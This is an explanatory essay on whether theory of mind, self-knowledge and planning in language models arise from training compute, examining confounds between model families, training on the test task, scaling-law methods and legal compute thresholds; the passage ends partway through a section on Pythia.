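# Do social and strategic abilities in language models come from training compute? Evidence within and across model families

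## What does it mean to say that an ability comes from scale?

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text. Developers have improved them largely by scaling them up, which means training bigger networks on more text with more computing power. Bigger models tend to do better on many tests, including tests of social and strategic abilities such as working out what another person believes, knowing something about oneself, or planning ahead. Scale may have produced these abilities, but many published comparisons cannot support that conclusion, because the big models in them differ from the small ones in many ways besides size.

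*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers mostly at Google, illustrates the difficulty. It tested five models on theory of mind, the ability to infer what others think, want and feel. The new test has seven stories of about 200 words, each with 20 true-or-false statements. Half of the statements concern plain facts in the story, and the other half concern mental states nested inside one another. The "order" of a statement is the number of mental states in the chain, so "I think you believe that she knows" is third-order. The test runs from the second order to the sixth. The models did not have to write an answer. Whichever of "true" and "false" a model gave the higher probability counted as its answer. For comparison, the researchers collected more than 29,000 responses from people in the UK, each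 of whom judged a single statement.

| Model | Parameters | Training after the main run | Theory of mind, % correct | Facts, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 35 billion | None | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | None | 59.3 | 59.6 |
| Flan-PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | Instructions | 84.3 | 93.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct (OpenAI) | 175 billion | Instructions | 52.5 | 62.9 |
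| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | Instructions, human feedback | 88.6 | 94.3 |
| Humans | | | 90.4 | 97.5 |

Guessing gives 50%, and LaMDA scored exactly that by answering "true" every time. Street and colleagues saw an effect of size, since the two best models were also, by their estimate, the two largest. They suggested that a potential for theory of mind might arise somewhere between 175 billion and 540 billion parameters, and that models might then need fine-tuning (further training after the main run) to display it. The journal version, *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026), replaced "capacities" with "performance" in places but kept the suggested breakpoint.

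The data cannot establish a size threshold. GPT-4 doesn't help locate one, because OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size and the 1.7 trillion parameters mentioned in the paper is an outside estimate from a newsletter. The figure of 175 billion for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is also uncertain, because the source cited for it is a 2022 OpenAI paper that predates the model.

The gap between PaLM and Flan-PaLM is harder to explain by scale. The two models have the same number of parameters and the same main training run, and differ only in the instruction training that Google gave Flan-PaLM afterwards, so size explains none of the 25-point difference in their scores. By comparison, PaLM is about fifteen times larger than LaMDA, and neither was fine-tuned. PaLM scored nine points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

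It is also doubtful that the 25 points measure theory of mind. PaLM did no better on the factual statements, which require only recall, than on the ones about mental states. (The team's discussion describes PaLM and GPT-3.5 as good at the factual task, which seems inconsistent with their scores of 60% and 63%.) PaLM also answered "true" 73% of the time when the question offered "true or false", but 47% of the time when it offered "false or true". Flan-PaLM's answers hardly changed. Most likely, PaLM had trouble with the true-or-false format itself, and instruction training fixed this. It is unknown how much PaLM could have inferred about the characters in a format that suited it.

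The remaining evidence for the breakpoint is a contrast between GPT-3.5 and Flan-PaLM, two instruction-trained models from different companies. Finding a real breakpoint would require a series of models that differ only in size, in which the smaller ones fail and the larger ones succeed. Street and colleagues had no such series, and they acknowledged that testing their hypothesis would require more models with public parameter counts and training methods.

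### Parameters, tokens and compute

"Scale" can refer to several quantities. A model's parameters are the numbers in its network that training adjusts. Model size usually means the number of parameters, N, and "12B" in a model's name stands for 12 billion parameters. A token is a word or part of a word, and D is the number of tokens a model processes in training, including repeats. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, often written as FLOPs (floating-point operations).

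A simple formula connects the three:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 in 6ND is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the network multiplies each parameter by some input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes about two operations per parameter. The backward pass then calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. Six operations for each of N parameters, over D tokens, gives 6ND. This is an approximation that leaves out some of the computation needed to handle long texts. For networks that use only some of their parameters on any one token, N should be the number in use.

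Two models show what the formula does to the word "larger". Pythia is a set of models that the research group EleutherAI built for scientific study, in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, report that every size trained on about 300 billion tokens. For the largest:

6 × (12 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens:

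6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

Llama 3.1 8B has two-thirds as many parameters as Pythia 12B but was trained on fifty times as much text, so it used about 33 times the compute. If it also scored higher on some test, a graph of score against parameters would slope down, and a reader would conclude that size hurts, while a graph of the same scores against compute would slope up. Neither graph isolates a cause, since Meta and EleutherAI also used different data.

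Within Pythia the ambiguity disappears, because D is the same for every size and C therefore rises in step with N. As a result, comparisons among the finished Pythia models cannot separate an effect of parameters from an effect of compute. Estimated compute also depends on which parameters are counted. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers and back. This makes little difference for the 12B model, but the model named 70M has only about 19 million parameters without them, so leaving them out lowers its estimated compute by a factor of almost four.

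All of this requires published values of N and D. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the parameter count comes with the files. But Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* that most providers of closed models do not publish the size, the number of training tokens, or even whether and how they trained the model to follow instructions. A researcher who plots such a model's ability against scale has to guess its scale.

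### Families and variants

A model family is a group of models of several sizes that one developer releases under one name and version, such as Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Trott and colleagues point out that members of a family typically share features such as the pretraining method but differ in size or in later training. Pretraining is the long main run in which a model learns to predict text. In a within-family sweep, researchers run one test on several sizes of the same family. In a cross-family comparison, they run the test on models from different families and treat the scores as one trend, which mixes the effect of scale with the effects of all the other differences between developers' models.

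Each size in a family may come in more than one variant. The base variant has only been pretrained. It continues text, so it may treat a question as the start of a list of questions. The instruct variant has been trained further to follow instructions, often guided by people's ratings of its answers. A reasoning variant has had still more training to reason at length before it answers. This reasoning uses compute every time the model answers, and C does not include that compute.

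Street and colleagues compared base and instruct variants across model families. The only two models from the same family, PaLM and Flan-PaLM, are different variants of the same size, so the study does not compare models of different sizes within a family.

### Theory of mind, self-knowledge and planning

The usual test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which psychologists devised for children in the 1980s. For example, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room. While he is away, Mary moves the book to a basket. The person being tested has to say where John will look when he comes back for the book. The right answer is the box, because John does not know that Mary moved the book. Anyone who considers only where the book is will say the basket.

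A tester can stop the story at "John looks for the book in the" and compare the probabilities a language model gives to "box" and "basket" as the next word. The model might give "box" a higher probability for a shallow reason, such as the story mentioning it first. Trott and colleagues therefore used matched versions of each story. In half of them the first character sees the move, so "basket" is the right answer. The versions also vary which place is mentioned first and which last. Twelve scenarios in sixteen versions each make 192 passages. A model passes only if its probabilities follow what the character knows.

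Self-knowledge here means a model's accurate information about itself, such as whether an answer it just gave is likely to be right or how it would respond to another question. Testers typically ask a model how confident it is in each of many answers, then check whether the high-confidence answers are right more often than the rest. A related ability is evaluation awareness, which is information in a model or its answers that distinguishes tests from real use. Testers can check for it by showing a model records of both and asking which is which.

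Planning means choosing present steps to reach a later goal. Researchers test planning with puzzles that require a sequence of moves, or with games in which a good move depends on what the opponent will do next. Some also look inside the network for latent planning, an internal representation of a later word or goal that shapes the words before it, as when a poet has a rhyme in mind before writing the line.

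All of these tests measure abilities only indirectly. As PaLM's trouble with true-or-false questions suggests, a score can rise because the model has become better at taking the test.

### Correlation, cause and necessity

A model's score on such a test depends on its number of parameters (N), its number of training tokens (D), and everything else about how its developer made it (X). X includes the choice of data, the design of the network, and the instruction training. Someone who says that an ability "comes from scale" may be making any of three claims about N, D and X, and each claim needs different evidence.

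The weakest claim is that scores are positively correlated with N or C among the models tested. This correlation can help predict how the next model will score if it resembles the earlier ones, but it can hold even if scale has no effect on scores. For example, if developers gave instruction training only to their largest models, that training alone could make scores rise with size.

The causal claim is that more compute would raise the score if X stayed the same. Testing this requires models that differ only in scale, or a family whose developer came close to that. The claim is also ambiguous because compute can grow through more parameters or more text, and these may affect a given ability differently. The effect may also depend on X. More compute might improve instruct variants a lot and base ones very little, so there would be no single effect of compute. Street and colleagues' hypothesis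 has this form, since it proposes a potential that shows only after fine-tuning.

The stronger claim of necessity is that no model below some amount of compute has the ability, whatever its X. A single small model that passes a sound test refutes this claim, but failures by small models can't prove it, because there might be data and training that would produce the ability but that nobody has yet found. The claim is easier to defend if it is limited to the methods of a given year. Even then, compute can be hard to count, because in distillation a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and the small model's C leaves out the compute that went into the larger one.

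More compute may well cause higher scores without being necessary for them, since better data might achieve the same scores with less compute. Even if a certain scale is necessary, it may not be enough. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, was well above any breakpoint that Street and colleagues had in mind, and it scored 59%. Their breakpoint is a minimum number of parameters they claim is necessary, rather than a minimum amount of compute, and their evidence for it is a correlation across five models.

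### Compute thresholds in law

The distinction matters for law because some rules use training compute as a proxy for ability when they assign duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classed as posing systemic risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives this figure in the text as of 27 July 2026. Llama 3.1 8B was trained with about a fourteenth of that compute. California's 2025 law sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A presumption like the EU's requires only a dependable correlation between compute and ability. Under the Act's recitals, in an extract from the law firm Mishcon de Reya,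 thresholds should be "strong predictors" of what a model can do. Exempting every model below the threshold would require the stronger claim that this much compute is necessary, and the EU does not exempt them all. The Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its compute, and a provider above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The threshold also becomes outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although Article 51 requires one when necessary. In the United States, David Sacks, a former AI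 adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 to a proposed cutoff at the same 10²⁵, arguing that it would burden smaller developers. Leading models are at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

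## Why can't models from different families be put on one curve?

A cross-family comparison fits one line to every developer's models, much as a legal compute threshold applies one number to all of them. The slope of that line measures the effect of scale only if a given amount of compute produces about the same ability in every family, which it usually doesn't.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compare three open families that illustrate the problem:

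| Family | Developer | Trained | Sizes compared | Training tokens | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | October 2022 | 70M to 12B | 0.3 trillion | The Pile, a collection of curated datasets |
| Llama 2 | Meta | July 2023 | 7B to 70B | 2 trillion | Mostly web text |
| Qwen 1.5 | Alibaba | January 2024 | 0.5B to 14B | 2.4 to 4 trillion | A mixture that includes instruction data |

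Model families differ in the kind of training data they use as well as the amount. Instruction data consist of questions or tasks paired with good answers, and developers traditionally used them only to train the instruct variant. Alibaba mixed some into the pretraining data for Qwen 1.5, so even its base models had some training in answering questions. Pythia's base models probably had very little.

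A model's release date is a proxy for what developers had learned by then about filtering text, running long training jobs and preparing models for popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). If the larger models in a comparison are also newer, a graph of score against size makes that progress look like an effect of size. Models also differ in architecture, the design of the network. Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, uses only some of its parameters on each token, so its total parameter count overstates the computation it does per token. The purpose of post-training, the training that follows the main run, has also shifted. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the developers of early chat models such as Llama 2 Chat aimed mainly for answers that people preferred, whereas later developers explicitly aimed for higher benchmark scores.

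Exposure to the format of the test is harder to see. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call it "training on the test task" when developers use any knowledge about a test to decide what a model trains on. The term excludes training on leaked test questions, which is widely regarded as cheating. A developer might add multiple-choice questions from other sources, or try several mixtures of data and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores, as Google did for Gemma and Meta did for Llama 3. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an automated version of this. The method ranks a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to individual benchmark questions, trains a classifier on the rankings, and uses it to filter the whole pool of pretraining text. Even the top-ranked documents resemble the questions only moderately, so the method does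 not work by adding the answers to the training data.

### An example with four models

Suppose family A has models with 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, which score 50 and 60 on a test. A newer family, B, has models with 10 billion and 100 billion parameters, which score 75 and 85 on the same test. In each family, a tenfold increase in size adds 10 points.

To fit one line through all four models, count size in tenfold steps, so that x is 0 for 1B, 1 for 10B and 2 for 100B. The average x is 1 and the average score is 67.5. For each model, multiply its distance from the average x by its distance from the average score. Adding up these products and dividing by the sum of the squared distances in x gives the slope:

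slope = (17.5 + 0 + 0 + 17.5) ÷ (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 17.5

The single line overstates the effect of size by three-quarters. It still appears to fit well, accounting for 84% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.84).

The extra 7.5 points come from the difference between the families. A's models average 55 at x = 0.5, and B's average 80 at x = 1.5, so a line through the two averages rises by 25 points per step. Half of the variation in size is within families and half is between them, so the pooled slope is midway between the within-family slope of 10 and the between-family slope of 25.

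A family intercept removes the error. It is a term in the regression that lets each family have its own baseline:

score = a_f + b × x

Here b is a slope that all families share, and a_f is the baseline of family f. The best fit, with b = 10 and baselines of 50 for A and 65 for B, passes through all four points. For a B model with a trillion parameters, the pooled line predicts 102.5 points out of 100, while the equation with family baselines predicts 95. For a 100B model in family A, they predict 85 and 70, respectively.

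The intercepts don't explain the 15-point gap between the families. Better data, a later date, a different architecture or more exposure to the test could each account for it. Testing ten more model sizes in each family would give a very precise slope, but it wouldn't show which of these factors caused the gap. To separate their effects, researchers need many families with different combinations of these factors.

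A standard formula from survey statistics shows how quickly extra models from the same family lose their value. If n models come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between models in the same family once size is accounted for, then for a question about differences between families the models are worth only this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the correlation between models in the same family (ρ) is 0.8, 56 models from seven families of eight provide about as much information as 8 independent models. The same number of models from 28 families of two provides about as much as 31. The number of families also limits conclusions about the slope. If the benefit of size varies between families, a study of two families provides only two slopes, however many models it includes.

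A family with only one size adds nothing to the estimate of a shared slope, because its intercept can fit its score exactly. So a regression with family intercepts could not have estimated an effect of size from Street and colleagues' five models.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured how much one of these differences matters. They took 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, whose training tokens were public, and calculated compute as 6ND. They tested the models on MMLU, a large set of four-option questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. Then they divided the models at November 2023, because from about then developers' technical reports began to mention practices that might amount to training on the test task. With the paper's date variable renamed "New", the regression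 was:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × New + r

A is the share of correct answers, and r is the share expected from guessing. The max term keeps predicted scores flat until log compute reaches a threshold, c, after which they rise with slope α. "New" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the rest, so θ is the average advantage of newer models at equal compute. This date term works like a family intercept, but with two baselines instead of one per family.

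Newer models were ahead by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems from two public datasets for GSM8K. Each model went through the material three times. For a 7B model, the multiple-choice training takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, about 1/20,000 of the compute Meta used to pretrain Llama 2 7B.

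After this, the gap was about half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved much more than the newer ones, some of them from chance to well above it. The same thing happened with 36 instruct and chat models, where the newer ones had led by 6 points on MMLU and 15 on GSM8K.

Differences between families shrank in the same way. Before the extra training, Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of compute, and Pythia models of every size scored at chance on both tests. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same trend. The study also found that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters but was trained with a similar amount of compute.

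The date comparison includes 56 models but fewer independent cases. Only 20 of the models date from after November 2023, and these come from about ten families. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accounted for this by treating each family as one group when they calculated standard errors. They also tried cutoffs of September 2023 and January 2024 and got similar results.

Another of their checks shows how easily grouping models by a single trait can mislead when there are few families. They divided the models by language instead of date. Models trained on both English and Chinese text led the mainly English ones by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K, and equal fine-tuning removed this lead too. The developers who used Chinese text probably also tended to give their models more practice on test-like material, since Chinese text itself is unlikely to help with English maths problems.

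Some gaps remained after equal fine-tuning. The table shows how far newer models led at equal compute, in percentage points, on seven more tests in the same study.

| Test | What it asks for | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | School science | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | Common sense | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 1.4 | 0.2 |
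| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | Knowledge, with ten options | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH, hardest level | Competition maths | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The gaps that remained on MMLU Pro and MATH were statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that their training material was a poor match for these tests, since most of its questions had four options and few used the mathematical notation found in MATH. When they cut the MMLU Pro questions to four options each, the gap fell from 4.9 points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant, which supports their explanation for that test. They have no similar check for MATH, so newer models may really be somewhat better at hard maths than older models trained with the same compute.

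### Does the fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

One objection is that training on 600,000 maths problems might itself teach a model mathematics. Equal scores afterwards could then be a result of this shared training, and would be weak evidence of what each model had gained from pretraining.

The best answer to this comes from an experiment with no extra training. In the usual MMLU format, the model is given four lettered options and must pick one. In "cloze" scoring it is given only the question, and its answer is whichever option it rates as the most probable continuation. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rescored MMLU this way, the lead of newer models fell from about 7 points to less than 1. They also did the reverse with ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze scoring. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, but led by 12 and 11 points when the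 same questions were rewritten as lettered multiple choice. At equal compute, the newer models' advantage apparently came from handling lettered options better, not from greater knowledge. Leaked questions can't easily explain this, since a model that had memorised the answers should do well in either format.

The researchers also recreated the gap by fine-tuning a set of older models on the test material and comparing them with untouched copies. The fine-tuned models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, close to the original leads of newer models. After both sets received further training, the difference fell to about half a point. A classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K score could tell older models from newer ones 74% of the time. Once the older models had been fine-tuned, its accuracy fell to 53%, compared with 50% for guessing.

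All this assumes, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state, that practice saturates. If a newer model has already seen many multiple-choice questions, training every model on another 100,000 will make them equal only if more practice eventually stops helping and every model has reached that point. The older models caught up, which is some evidence that they all reached it.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, also bears on the objection. The researchers fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and measured each model's perplexity on documents from 2025 that none of the models could have seen. Perplexity is low when a model predicts ordinary text well. Among base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning predicted the rankings after it, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.78,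 which means that about 89% of all pairs of models come in the same order in both rankings. If fine-tuning had created the abilities from nothing, there would be no reason for perplexity beforehand to predict the rankings so well. Among instruct models the average τ was only 0.51, which the researchers attribute to instruction training making perplexity a poor guide.

The objection seems mostly answered for multiple-choice tests, but it is stronger for GSM8K. None of these studies removed the GSM8K gap by changing the scoring alone, so some of the equalising there may be real teaching. The GSM8K estimate is also rough. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' causal analysis, the part of the newer models' lead that is unrelated to practice is estimated at zero with a standard error of 3.2 points, so a true difference of 6 points in either direction would be compatible with the result.

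Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Researchers who fine-tune every model on the same data before comparing them could therefore get quite different results depending on which data they choose.

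Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs no training set. It first trains the model on a single question with a known answer, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. It then trains the model on the test questions without their answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often over repeated attempts. The results barely differed when the researchers trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half, which eases the concern that training on the test questions inflates the scores.

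They used the method to compare base models with variants trained further in mathematical reasoning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the variants' published scores averaged 27 points above the base model's. After the practice, this lead almost disappeared. Only models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, stayed consistently ahead. Much of the reasoning variants' advantage may therefore come from familiarity with the task, while distillation seems to give a more lasting advantage.

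Developers also have commercial reasons to keep preparing for tests. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a mathematical analysis of competition between developers, proves that current benchmarks create a game with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing its strategy alone. According to the paper, fine-tuning every model before the test would, under mild conditions, create a game with a single equilibrium in which models rank by their underlying quality.

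### Social and planning tests

The adjustment has barely been applied to tests of social and strategic abilities. The closest test that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used is MuSR, a set of long stories that includes some about where a character would look for an object. Equal fine-tuning removed the newer models' entire lead on MuSR. But that lead was only 1.5 points, and the best and worst models were only about 12 points apart, so there was little for any adjustment to explain. They also reported MuSR as a single score, which combines the stories about objects with murder mysteries and problems of assigning people to jobs.

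Zhang and colleagues included one social test, Social-IQA, which asks commonsense questions about everyday interactions, such as why someone acted as they did. The average agreement (τ) between the ranking of models on Social-IQA and their rankings on the other 23 tests rose from about 0.60 before fine-tuning to about 0.73 afterwards. Agreement rose for 274 of the study's 276 pairs of tests, and both exceptions involve Social-IQA. Its agreement with CommonsenseQA, a test of general common sense, fell from 0.72 to 0.59, and its agreement with the maths test MathQA fell from 0.74 to 0.67. Two pairs out of 276 are weak evidence, and the drops could be noise, but they give some reason not to assume that social tests will behave exactly like tests of knowledge once preparation is equal.

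Zhang and colleagues reported rankings and did not estimate how much Social-IQA scores rise with size. No published study appears to have fine-tuned models equally on a false-belief task or a planning game and then measured the slope within or across families. Practice with lettered options may matter less for Trott and colleagues' false-belief test, which compares the probabilities of two words, much as cloze scoring does. Families could still differ in how many false-belief stories their training data contained.

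### Using many families at once

Fine-tuning dozens of models is expensive, and it is often impossible for closed ones. Statisticians can instead keep the raw scores and build the differences between families into the equations. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, did this with 77 base models from 21 families. They assume that a few underlying capabilities, S, explain how a model does on every test. Three equations link these capabilities to the rest:

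| Equation | In words |
|---|---|
| σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β·S + α | A model's error rate on the test of interest, E, depends on a weighted sum of its capabilities. |
| S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f | Within family f, capabilities rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. |
| B ≈ γ·S | A model's error rate on each ordinary benchmark, B, is also a weighted sum of its capabilities. |

The function σ⁻¹ maps error rates, which lie between 0 and 1, onto an unbounded scale. On that scale, an improvement from 98% to 99% correct is a much larger step than one from 50% to 51%. The weights β and γ and the constant α are the same for all families. Only the equation for compute has family-specific terms, a slope θ_f and an intercept ν_f. Families therefore differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but two models with the same capabilities should do equally well on the test of interest,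 even if they come from different families.

To estimate the capabilities, Ruan and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the combination that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation between models. The top three account for about 97%. Within each family, the first component rises almost linearly with log compute (R² above 0.9).

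That R² is weaker evidence of a trend in any single family than it seems, because many families have only three to five model sizes. A line through three points of pure noise reaches an R² above 0.9 about one time in five. But noise would not produce such lines in family after family, so the overall pattern is probably real.

Ruan and colleagues also convert every model to a common scale by calculating how much compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. In the four-model example, family B's 10B model scores 75, which is 25 points above A's 1B model. Family A gains 10 points with each tenfold increase in size, so it would need 2.5 such increases, to about 316 billion parameters, to match that score. On an A-equivalent scale, B's 10B model therefore counts as a 316B model. All the models now lie on one curve, but the horizontal axis now measures ability in units of size.

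The method accurately predicts the scores of models trained with more compute. Ruan and colleagues fitted their equations to the 47 models that used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 that used more. On tasks that other researchers had described as emergent, these predictions were much more accurate than ones based on compute alone. The team also published predictions for models that had not yet been released, and these were accurate for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B.

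The method even works for models of unknown size. AgentBench and AgentBoard test whether a model can carry out tasks over many steps, so they come closer to testing planning than most benchmarks do. Using instruct models, Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of performers (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and accurately predicted their results from those of weaker models. The predictions depended heavily on programming scores.

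### Sharing a slope across families

Giving every family its own slope and intercept takes several models per family. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, economise by letting all families share the slopes. Their method, whose name is short for "skills scaling laws", describes each underlying skill as follows, in the notation used here for parameters and tokens:

skill = α_f + β₁ log N + β₂ log D + β₃ (log N × log D)

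Only α_f, the family intercept, differs between families. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret it as the family's efficiency and note that in practice it reflects every hidden factor, including data quality and post-training. Because families share the other terms, one model's score is enough to estimate α_f for a new family. Suppose many earlier families show a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in size, and the only model in a new family has 10 billion parameters and scores 70. A 100-billion-parameter model in that family, trained on the same number of tokens, should then score about 80.

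Sloth also treats parameters and tokens separately, whereas Ruan and colleagues combine them into compute. The last term lets the gain from more parameters depend on the number of training tokens, and vice versa. Treating the two separately allows models with equal compute to have different skills, which matters when comparing models like Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B.

Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the method to 12 benchmarks and 30 families, or 53 if base and instruct variants count separately. They also used the skills to predict results on other tasks, including a test of emotional intelligence. They assumed that families can start at different levels but benefit equally from extra parameters or text. If instruction training makes a social ability more responsive to size, as Street and colleagues' hypothesis implies, a shared slope will be too steep for base models and too shallow for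 instruct ones. The equations of Ruan and colleagues allow for such differences, but estimating them requires more models.

### Prediction and cause

Neither method shows that compute caused a score. This is clearest for GPT-4, since the prediction of its AgentBench result used only its scores on other benchmarks. A model that does well on programming and general knowledge will probably do well as an agent, so the prediction would be just as accurate if GPT-4's abilities came from unusually good data.

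For open families, the compute equation describes how capability changes with scale, and each family's intercept, α_f, removes the effect of whatever its members have in common. The intercepts don't explain why families differ. If a new family scores 15 points above an old one at equal compute, its α_f is correspondingly higher, but the equation doesn't show whether the cause was better training text or more practice with the test.

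In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) also questions what the components measure. Kearns applies a standard from psychology called construct validity, which a test has if it measures the trait it is meant to measure. Evidence for this comes from correlations. For example, two tests of mathematical reasoning should correlate with each other, and less with a test of geography. If every benchmark correlates strongly with every other, researchers have little reason to treat any particular ability as separate.

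Kearns argues that the dominant component in Ruan and colleagues' analysis is largely a proxy for model size. If so, we would expect it to rise with compute, and it would be of little use for measuring distinct capabilities. Principal component analysis also has no term for measurement error, so flaws in individual benchmarks, such as wrong answer keys, end up in the capability estimates. Psychologists' factor models include an error term but leave out model size, which strongly affects almost every score. Kearns's alternative combines the two approaches by having model size influence capabilities, which then influence scores along with some error. It predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the observational scaling laws did.

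"Proxy for size" may be too strong, at least for parameter counts. In Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, which Kearns reviews, one general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in benchmark scores, but parameter count explained only a quarter of the variation in that factor. Training compute seems to fit better when all the models are prepared the same way. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all their models before testing, the first component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%, and the component increased with pretraining compute across families. Within the Qwen models alone, its share reached 93%.

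The criticism affects how to interpret tests of social and strategic abilities. If a general component accurately predicts false-belief scores, theory of mind may improve as models become more capable overall, or the false-belief test may mostly measure general skill at tests. Deciding between these explanations would take several different theory-of-mind tests whose scores agree more with one another than with scores on tests of, say, arithmetic or history.

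Kearns also doubts that models form a population that anyone can sample from. Companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and new models quickly replace old ones. A confidence interval calculated from 21 or 30 families is therefore weak evidence about families that developers withheld or have yet to build.

A more basic limit of family intercepts is that they can only remove what is constant within a family. Alibaba trained the Qwen 1.5 models with up to 4B parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens and the 7B and 14B models on 4 trillion. Going from the 4B to the 7B model therefore multiplies the parameters by 1.75 but the compute by almost 3, and a family intercept can't separate the effect of parameters from that of compute.

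## How well controlled are the Pythia, Llama, Qwen and other open families?

The uneven training of Qwen 1.5 is a mild case of a common problem. In an ideal within-family sweep, the developer would train every size on the same text, in the same order, with the same recipe and the same post-training. The recipe includes the design of the network and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. Apart from chance, any difference in scores would then come from size. Open families fall short of this by very different amounts:

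| Family | Sizes | Training tokens | Data and checkpoints public? | Main differences between sizes, besides parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (EleutherAI) | 8, from 70M to 12B | 0.3 trillion each | Yes | Learning rate, shape of the network |
| OLMo 2 (Allen Institute for AI) | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4 trillion for 7B, 5 trillion for 13B | Yes | Amount of text |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 8B, 70B, 405B | About 15 trillion each | No | Meta used the 405B model to improve the others in post-training |
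| Llama 3.2 (Meta) | 1B, 3B | Up to 9 trillion | No | Pruned and distilled, unlike Llama 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | 2B, 9B, 27B | 2, 8 and 13 trillion | No | Amount of text; 2B and 9B distilled |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | 7, from 0.5B to 72B | About 18 trillion | No | Little disclosed |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 6, from 0.6B to 32B | 36 trillion each | No | Sizes up to 14B distilled in post-training |

A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The Qwen3 row leaves out two models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

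### Pythia: the best control, the weakest models

Pythia comes closest to being fully controlled because EleutherAI put consistency ahead of performance. At each of the 143,000 training steps, models of every size train on the same batch of 2.1 million tokens, and anyone can reconstruct which text a model had processed by any step. Biderman and colleagues trained the whole suite a second time on a copy of the data without near-duplicates.

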